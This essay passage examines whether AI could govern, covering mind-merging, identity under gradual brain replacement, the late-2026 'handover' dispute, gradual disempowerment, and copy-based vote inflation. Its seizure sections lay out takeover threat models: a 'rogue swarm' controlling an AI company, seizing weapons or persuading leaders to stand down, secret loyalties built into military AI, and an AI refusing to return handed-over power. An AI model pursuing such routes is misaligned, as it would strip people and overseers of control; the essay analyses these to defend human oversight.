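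The third condition, automatic endorsement, causes a different problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse what a language model tells them, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". It instead uses the term "AI extenders", from Hernández-Orallo and Vold, for systems that add to what a person can do without meeting this condition. Unlike notebooks, such systems adapt, and the person's own abilities may weaken or someone may manipulate her through the system. By the notebook standard, then, an AI becomes part of a legislator's mind only if she believes its summaries without checking them. This implies that people could merge with an AI by not paying attention, which would be strange.

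According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued in a 2025 article on generative AI that AI systems can in principle be components of a person's thinking, but that people need what he calls "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep outside thinking from degrading their own. Such habits can coexist with automatic endorsement, because people already do something similar with memory. They learn that they are bad with names and good with faces, so they double-check the names and trust the rest. The legislator could do the same with an AI system whose mistakes were familiar and stable, but if the operator keeps updating it, she has to keep relearning what its mistakes are.

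### Testing the legislator against the conditions

When she uses a chatbot as an assistant, she can meet the first two conditions by relying on it and keeping it on her phone. If she reads its answers critically, she fails the third. If she has stopped checking them, she meets the third but still fails the fourth, because the answers contain new information about a four-hundred-page bill she never read, whereas Otto only gets back what he put into his notebook. Her ability to read the bill herself makes no difference. Smart and colleagues consider an Inga who remembers the museum's address but uses a notebook anyway, and they see little reason to deny that the notebook is part of her thinking when she uses it.

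The notebook argument fits an AI delegate less well. Information in Otto's notebook guides what Otto does, but a delegate negotiates or votes while the legislator is doing something else, and she learns about it later. It resembles a secretary more than a notebook. Clark and Chalmers do allow that a secretary, an accountant or a spouse could hold some of a person's beliefs, if there is enough trust, reliance and access. But the secretary would still be a separate person, with her own wishes and a right to resign. So something can be part of a person's mind, in their sense, and still be a separate agent. Even if the notebook argument is sound, then, it cannot supply the boundary premise that the loss-of-meaning claim is missing.

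It is unclear whether a brain-computer interface that only reads signals meets the conditions, because it gives her nothing to endorse. The headband, for example, read her unease about ambulances and turned it into an amendment. An interface that also wrote to her brain might deliver information that felt like memory, and she would endorse it automatically because she could not tell where it came from. Clark and Chalmers quote a science-fiction novel in which a character linked to a computer wonders, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" If she cannot tell, she fully meets the third condition, but she has also lost her best chance of noticing that somebody has changed the system.

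A joint mind would meet the first three conditions almost by definition. It could also meet the fourth if both parts had formed its beliefs together over many years. It would then be reasonable to say that she and the AI system think as a single mind. An operator who could update the AI part would still be outside the joint mind and could change how it votes.

### Treating AI as part of the self

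*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao 2026) drops the notebook conditions and focuses on how closely a person and an AI system have adapted to each other. It proposes three tests for when the system becomes part of how the person thinks, rather than only a model of it. The two must adapt to each other over a sustained period, for which Zhao suggests at least six months. The system must do the job as the person would, in both new and familiar situations, well enough that blind reviewers cannot tell its results from hers. It must also be causally involved in what she does.

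Zhao's account depends on functionalism, the view that a process counts as mental because of what it does, whatever it is made of. It also assumes that everything that matters about the abilities in question shows in behaviour. People who reject either assumption will say that the system imitates the legislator's judgement without containing any of it. Those who accept both still need a way to tell shared thinking from lost skill. Zhao suggests testing whether the person and system together do at least as well as the person did alone, including on unfamiliar problems. If the legislator and the system misjudge a new kind of bill that she could once have handled herself, she has lost a skill that the pair has not gained.

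One of Zhao's examples shows that an AI system could pass these tests while someone else controls it. Companies are collecting an employee's messages, decisions and documents to build an AI agent that answers colleagues and approves requests in the employee's place. Zhao writes that this process meets all three tests, but also that current versions capture only a snapshot, so it is doubtful that many of them adapt as the tests require. If a later version did pass, part of the employee's mind would run on the employer's computers, and the employer could keep using it after the employee had left. If the legislator's party built such an agent from her records, the party could preserve her old view of the hospital bill in that part of her mind after the rest had changed.

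Most work on controlling AI treats it as an outside agent that people must constrain. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) think this constraint comes too late, because AI now shapes what people attend to before they consciously deliberate. To make AI safe, they think designers should aim for person and system to regulate each other. People would remain responsible for setting goals and making value judgements, while AI would find patterns and draw inferences from large amounts of information. Gutoreva and colleagues warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without reflecting on it.

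This may well be good advice for designers. But having one side set the goals answers the question of who should be in charge, and the warning about surrender makes sense only if there are two sides. If the AI system decides which parts of the hospital bill the legislator notices, it also influences the goals she sets. Calling the system "part of the self" can describe how close the two have become, but not which of them prevails.

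### Replacing a brain piece by piece

So far the legislator has kept her brain. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a bundle called "Merge", which gradually augments all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. Suppose the legislator starts on the day she wins her seat, the transfer goes at an even pace, and her term lasts four years. By the next election, four fifths of her mental functions will have moved. Whether she is still the person the voters chose depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

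| View | What she cannot lose and still be herself | Does she still hold the seat after Merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-based materialism | Her brain and body | No, once the replacement has gone too far |
| Soul theory | An immaterial soul | Yes, if her soul stays, which no election official could check |
| Psychological continuity | Linked memories, beliefs and traits | Yes, if the changes preserve enough of them |
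| No-self view | Nothing, because there is no lasting self | No lasting self ever held it, so the law must decide on other grounds |

Turner and Schneider argue, without claiming to know which view is right, that someone who knowingly gives up a property she cannot exist without is doing something "tantamount to suicide", however clever the resulting being is. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), Schneider asks of a person who adds one enhancement after another, "At what point will you even be you?" TNW (2019) quotes her as saying that a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", but that any particular limit, such as 15 or 75 per cent of the brain, seems arbitrary.

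Advocates of merger often reply that a person is a pattern that can move to new hardware, as software can. In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* published in Nautilus, Schneider answers with an example from a novel, in which a dying man, Jake Sullivan, has his mind copied into an android. The copy wakes up healthy, but the original Jake leaves the scanner as ill as before. They have the same pattern but are two people, so having Jake's pattern cannot be enough to be Jake. One could add that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time, but that rules out survival by uploading. If the legislator had such a scan, the original would keep the seat, even if only the copy turned up to vote. This does not settle how many votes the two should have between them.

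The duplication argument is less effective against gradual replacement, which creates no duplicate and involves no jump through space. Schneider relies on uncertainty there. Computer chips might be unable to support consciousness, in which case the legislator's conscious life would end when chips replaced the wrong part of her brain. Or she might change too much to remain the same person. In either case, whatever remained could still remember the campaign and sincerely say that it had won the election. If Schneider's fear is justified, the elected member has died and her seat is vacant, but nobody knows to call a by-election.

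Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from the lack of a sharp limit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his cells until the result was exactly like Greta Garbo at the age of thirty. He would survive the replacement of a few cells but not of all of them, and it is hard to believe that a handful of cells somewhere in between makes the difference between life and death. Parfit concluded that "would it still be me?" is an empty question in the middle cases, because someone who knew everything about the resulting person's cells, memories and character would have no further fact to discover.

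Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as remembering what one did, carrying out earlier intentions, and keeping beliefs and traits. These connections can be many or few, so survival can be a matter of degree. Parfit would agree with Schneider that Jake and his copy cannot both be the original Jake. But he thought that being continued by two people could be about as good as ordinary survival, because each would have the connections that matter. Schneider advises caution because she thinks it is important whether the person herself survives. Someone who follows Parfit would ask how much of the person continues.

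Parfit's argument is probably the best philosophical support for the loss-of-meaning claim, since it shows how a question that sounds sensible can have no answer worth seeking. But it does not apply to political power. Halfway through the transfer, the company running the cloud either can or cannot alter the officeholder's vote on the hospitals, even if there is no fact about whether the officeholder is still the woman who won the seat.

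Parliament also cannot treat the seat as three fifths occupied, because it has to either count her vote or not. Another of Parfit's examples suggests a solution. A club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. There may be no answer to whether it is the same club, unless the original club had a rule for reconvening. A constitution could likewise include a rule that a seat falls vacant once a machine performs half of the member's mental functions, or that any such member must stand for re-election within a year. That share would be difficult to measure, and the limit would be arbitrary as a theory of what a person is, but countries already use voting ages, which are also arbitrary.

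Such a rule would have to specify what voters chose. Elections give a seat to a person, not to a list of promises. If voters chose the member because she promised to defend rural hospitals, any being that kept the promise might seem an acceptable replacement. But a member who breaks every promise usually keeps her seat until the next election, and a stranger cannot claim it just because he would keep them.

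### When several agents make up one

Even if the legislator and her AI system form a single agent, each could still be a separate agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies, courts and political parties can be agents in their own right if they form views, have aims and act on them fairly consistently. Their members remain agents. A company can decide to close a factory while every director still has private opinions about it.

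A group's view can even differ from the view of every member. The legislator, her AI system and her chief of staff might form a group agent that decides how she votes. All three agree that she should support the hospital bill only if three conditions hold: it would save money, patients would get better care in the larger hospitals, and ambulances would arrive in time. But they disagree about which of these conditions hold.

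| Question | Legislator | AI system | Chief of staff | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it save money? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would care improve? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would ambulances arrive in time? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should she support the bill? | No | No | No | No |

Each member rejects the bill because each thinks it fails one condition. But for each condition, a majority thinks the bill meets it. If the group votes on all four questions, it concludes that the bill meets every condition for support and that she should not support it, a contradiction that no member believes. If it votes only on the three conditions and derives its decision from the results, it supports a bill that all its members oppose.

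List and Pettit had proved in 2002 that the problem goes beyond simple majority voting. If members may hold any consistent views on linked questions like these, no procedure can always produce complete and consistent answers if it must treat members equally and decide every question in the same way, using only their answers to that question. To be a coherent agent, the group has to relax at least one of these constraints, for example by letting the three conditions override the direct vote or by letting one member decide.

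Forming a joint agent gives whoever makes that choice a new way to control her vote without changing anyone's opinion about hospitals. Whoever writes the questions can also control it, and an operator could do so by changing the AI system's answers. For example, if the group follows the three conditions and the system's answer on savings changes from yes to no, only the legislator still says yes to that question, and the group now opposes the bill.

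A defender of the loss-of-meaning claim might object that the voting example does not apply to a joint mind because its parts, unlike these three, would not hold separate opinions. But calling the pair one agent is not enough to establish this, since companies are agents and their directors often disagree. Even if the parts did not hold separate opinions, the operator would still have power over the AI part.

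People might become parts of larger agents that nobody set up. In her Lisbon lectures, Schneider (2024) argues that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network, and that separate AI services owned by different companies could organise themselves into opaque "megasystems" that escape the usual methods of alignment. Unlike a company, a megasystem might have no board, no register of directors and no procedure for removing them. A legislator who belonged to one might not know that it existed or whom to ask about its influence on her vote. A director who dislikes a company's decisions can also resign, but leaving a megasystem would be much harder for someone who kept half her memories in it.

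## Scenarios in which AI systems govern separately from people

Many people who expect AI systems to govern do not expect anyone to merge with them. AI systems could come to govern separately from people in at least four ways. People could elect or appoint an AI system, or they could give one permanent control. Institutions could gradually stop needing people, until people had no influence left. AI systems could also seize power. These routes differ in who acts, whether people consent and whether they could undo the result.

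### Election or appointment

An AI system could take office by election or appointment, as people do. Parliament would first have to change the law to let it stand for election, because election rules generally require candidates to be human. The system could then campaign and, if it won the most votes, vote on bills like any other member. A prime minister could also put an AI system in charge of a ministry. A few governments and campaigns have already tried to put AI systems in office, though only in name.

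Suppose the legislator loses her seat to an AI system that promised to save the rural hospitals. The voters consented to this as voters usually do, because the winning side chose the system and those who lost accepted the procedure. If they regretted the result, they could vote the system out at the next election.

That remedy depends on a fair election, and an AI system that also wrote most of what voters read about hospitals would have a large advantage over a human challenger. The operator could also update the system a year into the term, which would leave voters with a representative they had never chosen, without a by-election. A human member can change her mind too, but no company can change it for her overnight. The law could bar the operator from changing the elected version until the next election, although this would also preserve its mistakes. So a country that elected an AI system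 would need a rule about which changes make it a different system, much as Parfit's club needed a rule for reconvening.

### Deliberate handover

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a handover of power that many people in San Francisco regard as one of the better outcomes. A company builds an AI system far more capable than any person, and its engineers test it until they are satisfied that it means well. They or their government then put it in charge, and everyone else learns of the decision after it is made. People live comfortably but no longer steer their civilisation. Unlike an elected term, the handover has no end date. Teslo finds it hard to see how most of humanity could consent to this, or what democracy would mean afterwards.

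People could also hand over only some of their power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places five versions on a scale that starts from human control: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". On Teslo's reading, the blogger Scott Alexander seems to favour "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals they wanted, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

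Supporters often argue that government by AI systems would be safer. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, explains their reasoning by analogy with self-driving cars. Once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Similarly, supporters argue, once AI systems prevent disasters better than any official, it becomes irrational or even unethical to keep officials in control.

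Comparing an AI government to a self-driving car is reasonable when the question is how skillfully each does its job, but the car's passenger still chooses the destination. Almost everyone also agrees that arriving is better than crashing. People disagree about whether a few excellent hospitals are better than many small ones, and statistics like those on car accidents cannot settle that disagreement. Even if an AI system governed more skillfully than people, they could still reasonably want to choose its goals.

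The AI system would decide whether people could reverse a handover. If it returned power whenever they asked, they would have kept a veto, and the arrangement would be more like an appointment. If it refused because it knew better, they would have no remedy. The case for a handover therefore depends on Alexander's condition that people first establish that the system is aligned, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. A referendum could supply consent at the start, but the majority would be deciding for the minority and for everyone born later, and none of them would get a later vote.

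### The handover dispute of November and December 2026

Teslo's essay of 11 November opens with a remark by someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected an AI system to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He said he did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and it was better than everybody dying. Teslo objects that even the optimists have settled for a future in which people decide very little, and can barely explain how people would remain useful to one another.

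On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. Two days later Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, responded by writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month.

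Mills then reported on 25 November that an opposing view was common inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro recounts that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a single ruler might decide faster but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI. He was more favourable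 to letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since every large AI company sells systems that do more and more work with less and less supervision.

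However, Amodei's line between governing and completing a task is hard to draw. In a February interview with The New York Times, he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Sending the nearest free ambulance to a heart attack is a life-critical task, and few people would mind if an AI system did it well. But deciding how many ambulances each district should have is also life-critical, as is deciding how to vote on a hospital bill. A legislator who turned over every life-critical decision would give up much of her job. Amodei has also said that there will be many cases in which people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which helps, but someone still has to decide which cases those are.

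His critics have also made too much of his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) quotes it and points out that his post did not address his earlier statements. In Mills' fuller account, he was talking about research, where an AI system might supervise people as a professor supervises graduate students, but would not govern them.

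Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, concluded on 4 December that Amodei's denial that he supports handover matched his other public statements. Williams (2026) replied to the denial the next day in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours handover, although the general public strongly dislikes it.

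Both could be partly right, because a person can sincerely oppose handover while building the systems that make it hard to avoid. Mowshowitz thinks this is roughly the position of most AI companies, whose leaders have no better plan even though they know people do not want handover. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and keep people in control. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce such a limit. If Mowshowitz is right about the lack of a better plan, Amodei's private hopes matter less than whether anyone can describe a stable arrangement in which people remain in charge of systems much more capable than themselves.

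The dispute reached governments within days. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports his warning that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. Burnham had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. It described evidence that AI is speeding up the development of new models, but called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

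Burnham's principle rules out handover and seizure but gives less guidance on which humans should be in control. A country in which three executives controlled every important AI system would satisfy it. If the loss-of-meaning claim were true, nobody could tell whether a parliament whose members had merged with AI systems complied with the principle.

### Whether people could owe obedience to reasons they cannot follow

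Amodei's appeal to legitimacy raises a difficulty for any government by AI, including one that people had elected. The philosopher John Danaher gave a version of it in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), and it can be put in three steps:

1. A government has the right to rule only if the people it binds can understand its reasons and challenge them.
2. AI systems much more capable than people will often decide for reasons that people cannot follow.
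3. So such systems would have no right to rule, however good their decisions were.

Suppose an AI government closes the hospital nearest to a farmer, and its full justification is a calculation over millions of patient histories. The farmer asks why an ambulance now takes 50 minutes to reach him. If he cannot understand the only honest answer, he can obey or disobey, but he cannot argue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that people in general will end up in this position. Castro quotes him telling an audience that within five, ten or twenty years "we won't understand politics", although there will still be "clouds and trees and cats".

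The best reply is that the argument's first step sets too high a standard. Few voters can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, yet most accept its right to do so because elected politicians gave the bank its task, can question its governor and can change the law. On this view, people need to be able to check a government's work and remove that government from power, and they can do both without following every detail of how it reaches its decisions.

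The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can check even a very long proof without understanding it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and that Lean's community certified it a day after its release. Mathematicians have good reason to trust the proof, though nobody could read all of it.

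Still, a proof checker only confirms that a conclusion follows from its starting points, and political disagreements are mostly about the starting points. One example is whether better surgery justifies a longer ambulance journey, a question the farmer can understand. An AI government that showed him which trade-offs it had made, and let voters change them, could plausibly have a right to rule even if nobody could follow its calculations. He would also need some way of knowing that these were the real trade-offs and not just a story he would find persuasive.

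This reply works for an AI system that voters can remove. But people accept central banks because parliaments can overrule them, so the reply does little to justify handover.

### Gradual displacement

AI systems could also end up governing without anybody having decided that they should. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, resign or refuse to pay. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

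1. AI systems become cheaper or better than people at more and more jobs, including management and administration.
2. Organisations that replace people outdo those that keep them, so the rest have to follow.
3. Governments depend less on wages for revenue and less on people to carry out orders, and citizens lose much of their leverage.
4. Each change makes others easier. Companies that profit from automation can pay for campaigns against the rules that slow it down, for example.
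5. People still vote and own property, but they can no longer change the general direction.

In this scenario, everyone contributes a little to the end of human rule without intending it. People consent to many of the steps because each is convenient, but they never consent to the outcome. They could easily reverse the process at first. Later, reversing it would mean giving up a good deal of income and security, and countries would have to act together, since any country that went first would fall behind. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, claims that embracing AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to it whatever they set out to do.

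A legislator might keep her seat while AI systems replace her researchers, then the ministry's hospital planners, then the outside experts who used to testify against the ministry. When she later wants to reopen a rural hospital, only the AI system that recommended closing it is able to plan the reopening. Her vote counts as much as it ever did, but hardly anyone is left who can carry it out in a way the system did not suggest. In Bales' terms, people in this position are disenfranchised, though they may be quite comfortable.

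Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, but governments court them because they vote. If votes are enough to protect pensioners, they might protect everyone after automation. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who would object if a government cancelled elections, and who expect to grow old. If automation replaced those people, elections would have fewer defenders inside institutions.

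Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government does not need its people's taxes. Many have been undemocratic, and political scientists have long suspected a connection. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that people do not automatically lose political power when a government gets its money elsewhere, and that the strength of a country's institutions beforehand matters a great deal.

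### Seizure

In a seizure, AI systems take power without people's consent, and people could undo this only by force or if the systems gave up. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's description of how a seizure might begin. Companies hand more and more work to AI agents, until a "rogue swarm" controls an AI company and the development of its next systems. Governments and armies may by then depend on those systems, which could use that dependence to take power.

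Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company, doubts the military part. AI systems would have to want power, be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and meet people careless enough to let them. Steckler sees three ways they might try:

- They could take over existing weapons, most likely drones and other systems that an army had already automated.
- They could build their own weapons, in automated factories or by persuading people to make them.
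- They could get armies to stand down, by threatening or persuading leaders or by gaining control of something like a nuclear arsenal.

Steckler gives detailed reasons to doubt that AI systems could take over existing weapons. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is physically secured, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection. Steckler was personally responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and virtually none of it would have stopped working if AI agents had controlled the whole internet and power grid. Even today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, and crews have to launch the larger ones from catapults.

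Armies also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and US nuclear command used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Steckler grants that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them, especially as the world would grow more alert in the meantime.

This is good evidence against a sudden seizure in the next few years, but weaker evidence against a later one, because armies do modernise, if slowly, and war can speed this up. The obstacles are also not independent enough to support the argument. A system able to overcome one would probably be good at overcoming others, so their combined difficulty may be much smaller than it looks. An AI system would also not need to defeat two million troops if it persuaded a president to order them to stand down.

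Most of Steckler's obstacles involve tasks that a person must do or order. A group of AI systems and people can meet that requirement, but AI systems acting alone cannot.

### Teams of people and AI systems

Many kinds of work may pass through a period in which people working with AI systems outperform both people and AI systems on their own. People do better without AI before this period and contribute almost nothing after it. Chess players have argued for years about whether their game has reached the end of this period. A player with a computer can in principle do at least as well as the computer alone, because she can always play the move it suggests, but to do better she has to know when to overrule it. If her own idea is worse 999 times in a thousand, and she cannot recognise the exception, she does best by always playing the computer's move.

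Alpöge and Claude worked as a team of this kind on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Other ambitious people could form similar teams with other aims.

*Cyborg Takeover*, a post from December 2026, argues that such teams could seize power before AI systems could do so alone. This seems plausible given Steckler's obstacles. A general with a staff of AI planners can order crews to launch drones, and soldiers are used to obeying generals. A minister already has the passwords, the signature and the right to enter the building. The AI systems would supply planning and speed that previously required a large organisation, and a small group could keep its plans quiet more easily. Nobody outside the team would consent.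 People could reverse the seizure, as they have reversed other coups, if enough officials refused to cooperate, but a team with capable AI systems would need fewer officials.

A general who took power in a coup might at first rule together with AI planners. They would work closely together but not be merged, since either could in principle carry on without the other. The planners might then improve until the general's own ideas only made things worse. If he always followed their advice, he would formally remain the ruler, but their recommendations would determine what the government did. Power would have passed to the AI systems without a second coup, and possibly without the general noticing.

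The period of teamwork could end at different times in different parts of government. AI systems might plan military campaigns better than any general long before soldiers would take orders from an AI system. During that gap, AI systems and a person willing to act as their public representative would be very useful to each other. Teams could also work against a coup. A parliament would have a better chance of detecting one in time if its investigators had AI systems as good as the plotters', so unequal access among institutions is a reason to worry.

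### Rule by the people who own AI

Carvalho and Hadshar hold that the people who own AI may end up ruling. On this view, the AI systems are obedient, and the danger comes from the people who give them orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Rose Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, explains one way this could happen. Leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or resign. If obedient AI systems did their work, a leader would no longer need those people. A company could even build a secret loyalty into the systems it sold to an army, so that they appeared to serve the state while serving the company's head.

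In this scenario, the owners of AI systems gain power over everyone else, whereas gradual displacement leaves no specific person or group in charge. Few other people would have consented to the owners' rule. They might reverse it through courts and elections while those still worked, but they could hardly do so once the owners' AI systems ran the police.

Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the heads of AI companies already have too much say. Amodei had written that AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and Lovely replies that a democratic process would have begun by asking whether to build such AI at all. When Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, the company decided what to do with their answers. Amodei has suggested that representative governments might contribute to those principles,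 but told an interviewer in February that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow".

Anthropic's principles give it influence over a product, which so far falls well short of rule because they bind only Claude, not citizens. They would start to give Anthropic political power if most legislators used Claude to draft laws and decide how to vote, because a change in the principles could then shift many votes at once. Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, which is a fair reason not to simply give it to a government. He said he would prefer some joint oversight by several elected governments. Lovely objects that Amodei treats this as the work of years while expecting very powerful AI as soon as next year.

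The AI system's operator, and whoever controls the operator, would rule, so "owner" is a slightly misleading word for them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and someone who bought ten of them owns part of the company but cannot change Claude's instructions.

The owners of AI systems would rule only as long as the systems obeyed them. Mills reports that Musk still expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", in which case legal ownership would not give anyone control of the systems. If the owners lost control, the AI systems could come to govern separately from people. If the owners kept control, the people under them would have human rulers, but that might be no comfort.

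### What each scenario assumes

In all these scenarios except merger, people and AI systems remain distinct, so a voter could at least understand what it would mean to put an AI system into government. The scenarios differ in whether voting would have any effect.

| Scenario | What it assumes about identity | What it assumes about agency | Does "voting an AI into government" have a clear meaning? |
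|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Person and AI system become one being with no boundary inside it | The merged being has one set of goals and acts on them as a unit | No, if the loss-of-meaning claim is right, though voters could still choose between merged candidates |
| Human-AI teams | Person and AI system stay distinct but work closely together | They act jointly, and either may come to lead | Partly: voters elect the person, and the AI system comes too |
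| Owners' rule | AI systems are distinct from people and belong to some of them | AI systems carry out the aims of whoever controls them | Yes, but the power would go to the operator |
| Election or appointment | The AI system stays recognisably the same throughout its term | It can make an officeholder's decisions, and people can remove it | Yes |
| Deliberate handover | The AI system is distinct, and its values stay the same after it takes control | It acts on its own judgement, and people cannot overrule it | Yes, but it could be the last vote that matters |
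| Gradual displacement | People and AI systems stay distinct, although their work becomes entangled | Many people and systems act, and none of them has to aim at the result | Yes, but holding office would no longer determine much |
| Seizure | AI systems are distinct from people and opposed to them | AI systems have goals of their own and act together to gain power | Yes, but nobody would ask the voters |

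## Counting votes when people merge with, copy or delegate to AI systems

Election officials have to decide who can vote and how many votes each person gets. This becomes difficult if people can copy themselves, join minds or send software to vote for them. Giving each person one vote also does not guarantee equal power. If one AI system shapes the votes of ten thousand people, whoever runs the system may decide the result.

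### Copies on the electoral roll

"One person, one vote" works because people are easy to count. Each voter has one body, which can be at only one polling station at a time, and a new voter takes about eighteen years to grow up. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that some future AI systems would be harder to count, because they might split into any number of identical duplicates, merge them again or restore themselves from an old copy. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system would be, and therefore to how many votes it should have.

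Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an AI system could have a claim to vote under the philosopher John Rawls's definition of a citizen. Rawls considered anyone a full and equal member of society who can understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and can form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither ability requires feelings, so an AI system could have both without being conscious, though they do not believe current systems have both. Many people will reply that a being that cannot suffer has nothing at stake in an election. Since 2022, a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance. But the problem of counting would remain even if only humans could vote, because an uploaded human could copy herself too.

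Suppose the legislator's district has 60,000 voters, and an uploaded businessman wants its rural hospital closed. The night before the election, he makes 70,000 copies of himself. The copies all vote, then merge back into one the next morning. If each copy has a vote, he outvotes the whole district. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls a being that can divide and rejoin like this a "fission-fusion monster" and finds a problem both with giving every copy a vote and with making the copies share one.

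Copies could also become a majority of the electorate without anyone planning to rig a vote. A mind that copied itself once a day, and whose copies did the same, would number more than a billion after 30 days if there were enough computers to run them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, conclude that under ordinary democratic principles the digital majority would then gain political control, including over welfare payments and property law. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about a world of uploaded minds, asks whether democracy could survive this, and whether it should.

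Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share a single vote with their copies. To check that such a rule is not just prejudice against machines, they ask whether people would accept it for themselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, they would probably limit how fast anyone could reproduce. If they could duplicate themselves, they would probably change the constitution to stop the richest candidate from winning elections with the votes of their own clones.

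A shared vote seems fair just after the copying, when all the copies want the same things, but less fair once their lives have diverged. Ten years later, a copy of the legislator might be a nurse with friends, debts and opinions that the original does not share. Giving them half a vote each, or making them agree on one, would treat the nurse as an extension of the legislator. James Mill argued in 1820 that women did not need votes because their fathers or husbands already represented their interests, an argument few people now find convincing.

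A waiting period would deal with both cases. Copies could share their maker's vote at first and gain their own after, say, eighteen years of separate life. This fits Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view that being a person takes time. They say an AI system that runs for only a few minutes might have feelings, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. The law would have to count calendar years, because a digital mind that thought a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience eighteen years in under a week.

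But a rule about copies would not stop a company from designing 70,000 distinct minds that all favour closing the hospital. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They would allow a state to limit the political power of illegally made copies, to discourage people from making them. This punishes the copies for what their maker did. Regulating the creation of minds in advance seems better, because it avoids denying the vote to people who already exist.

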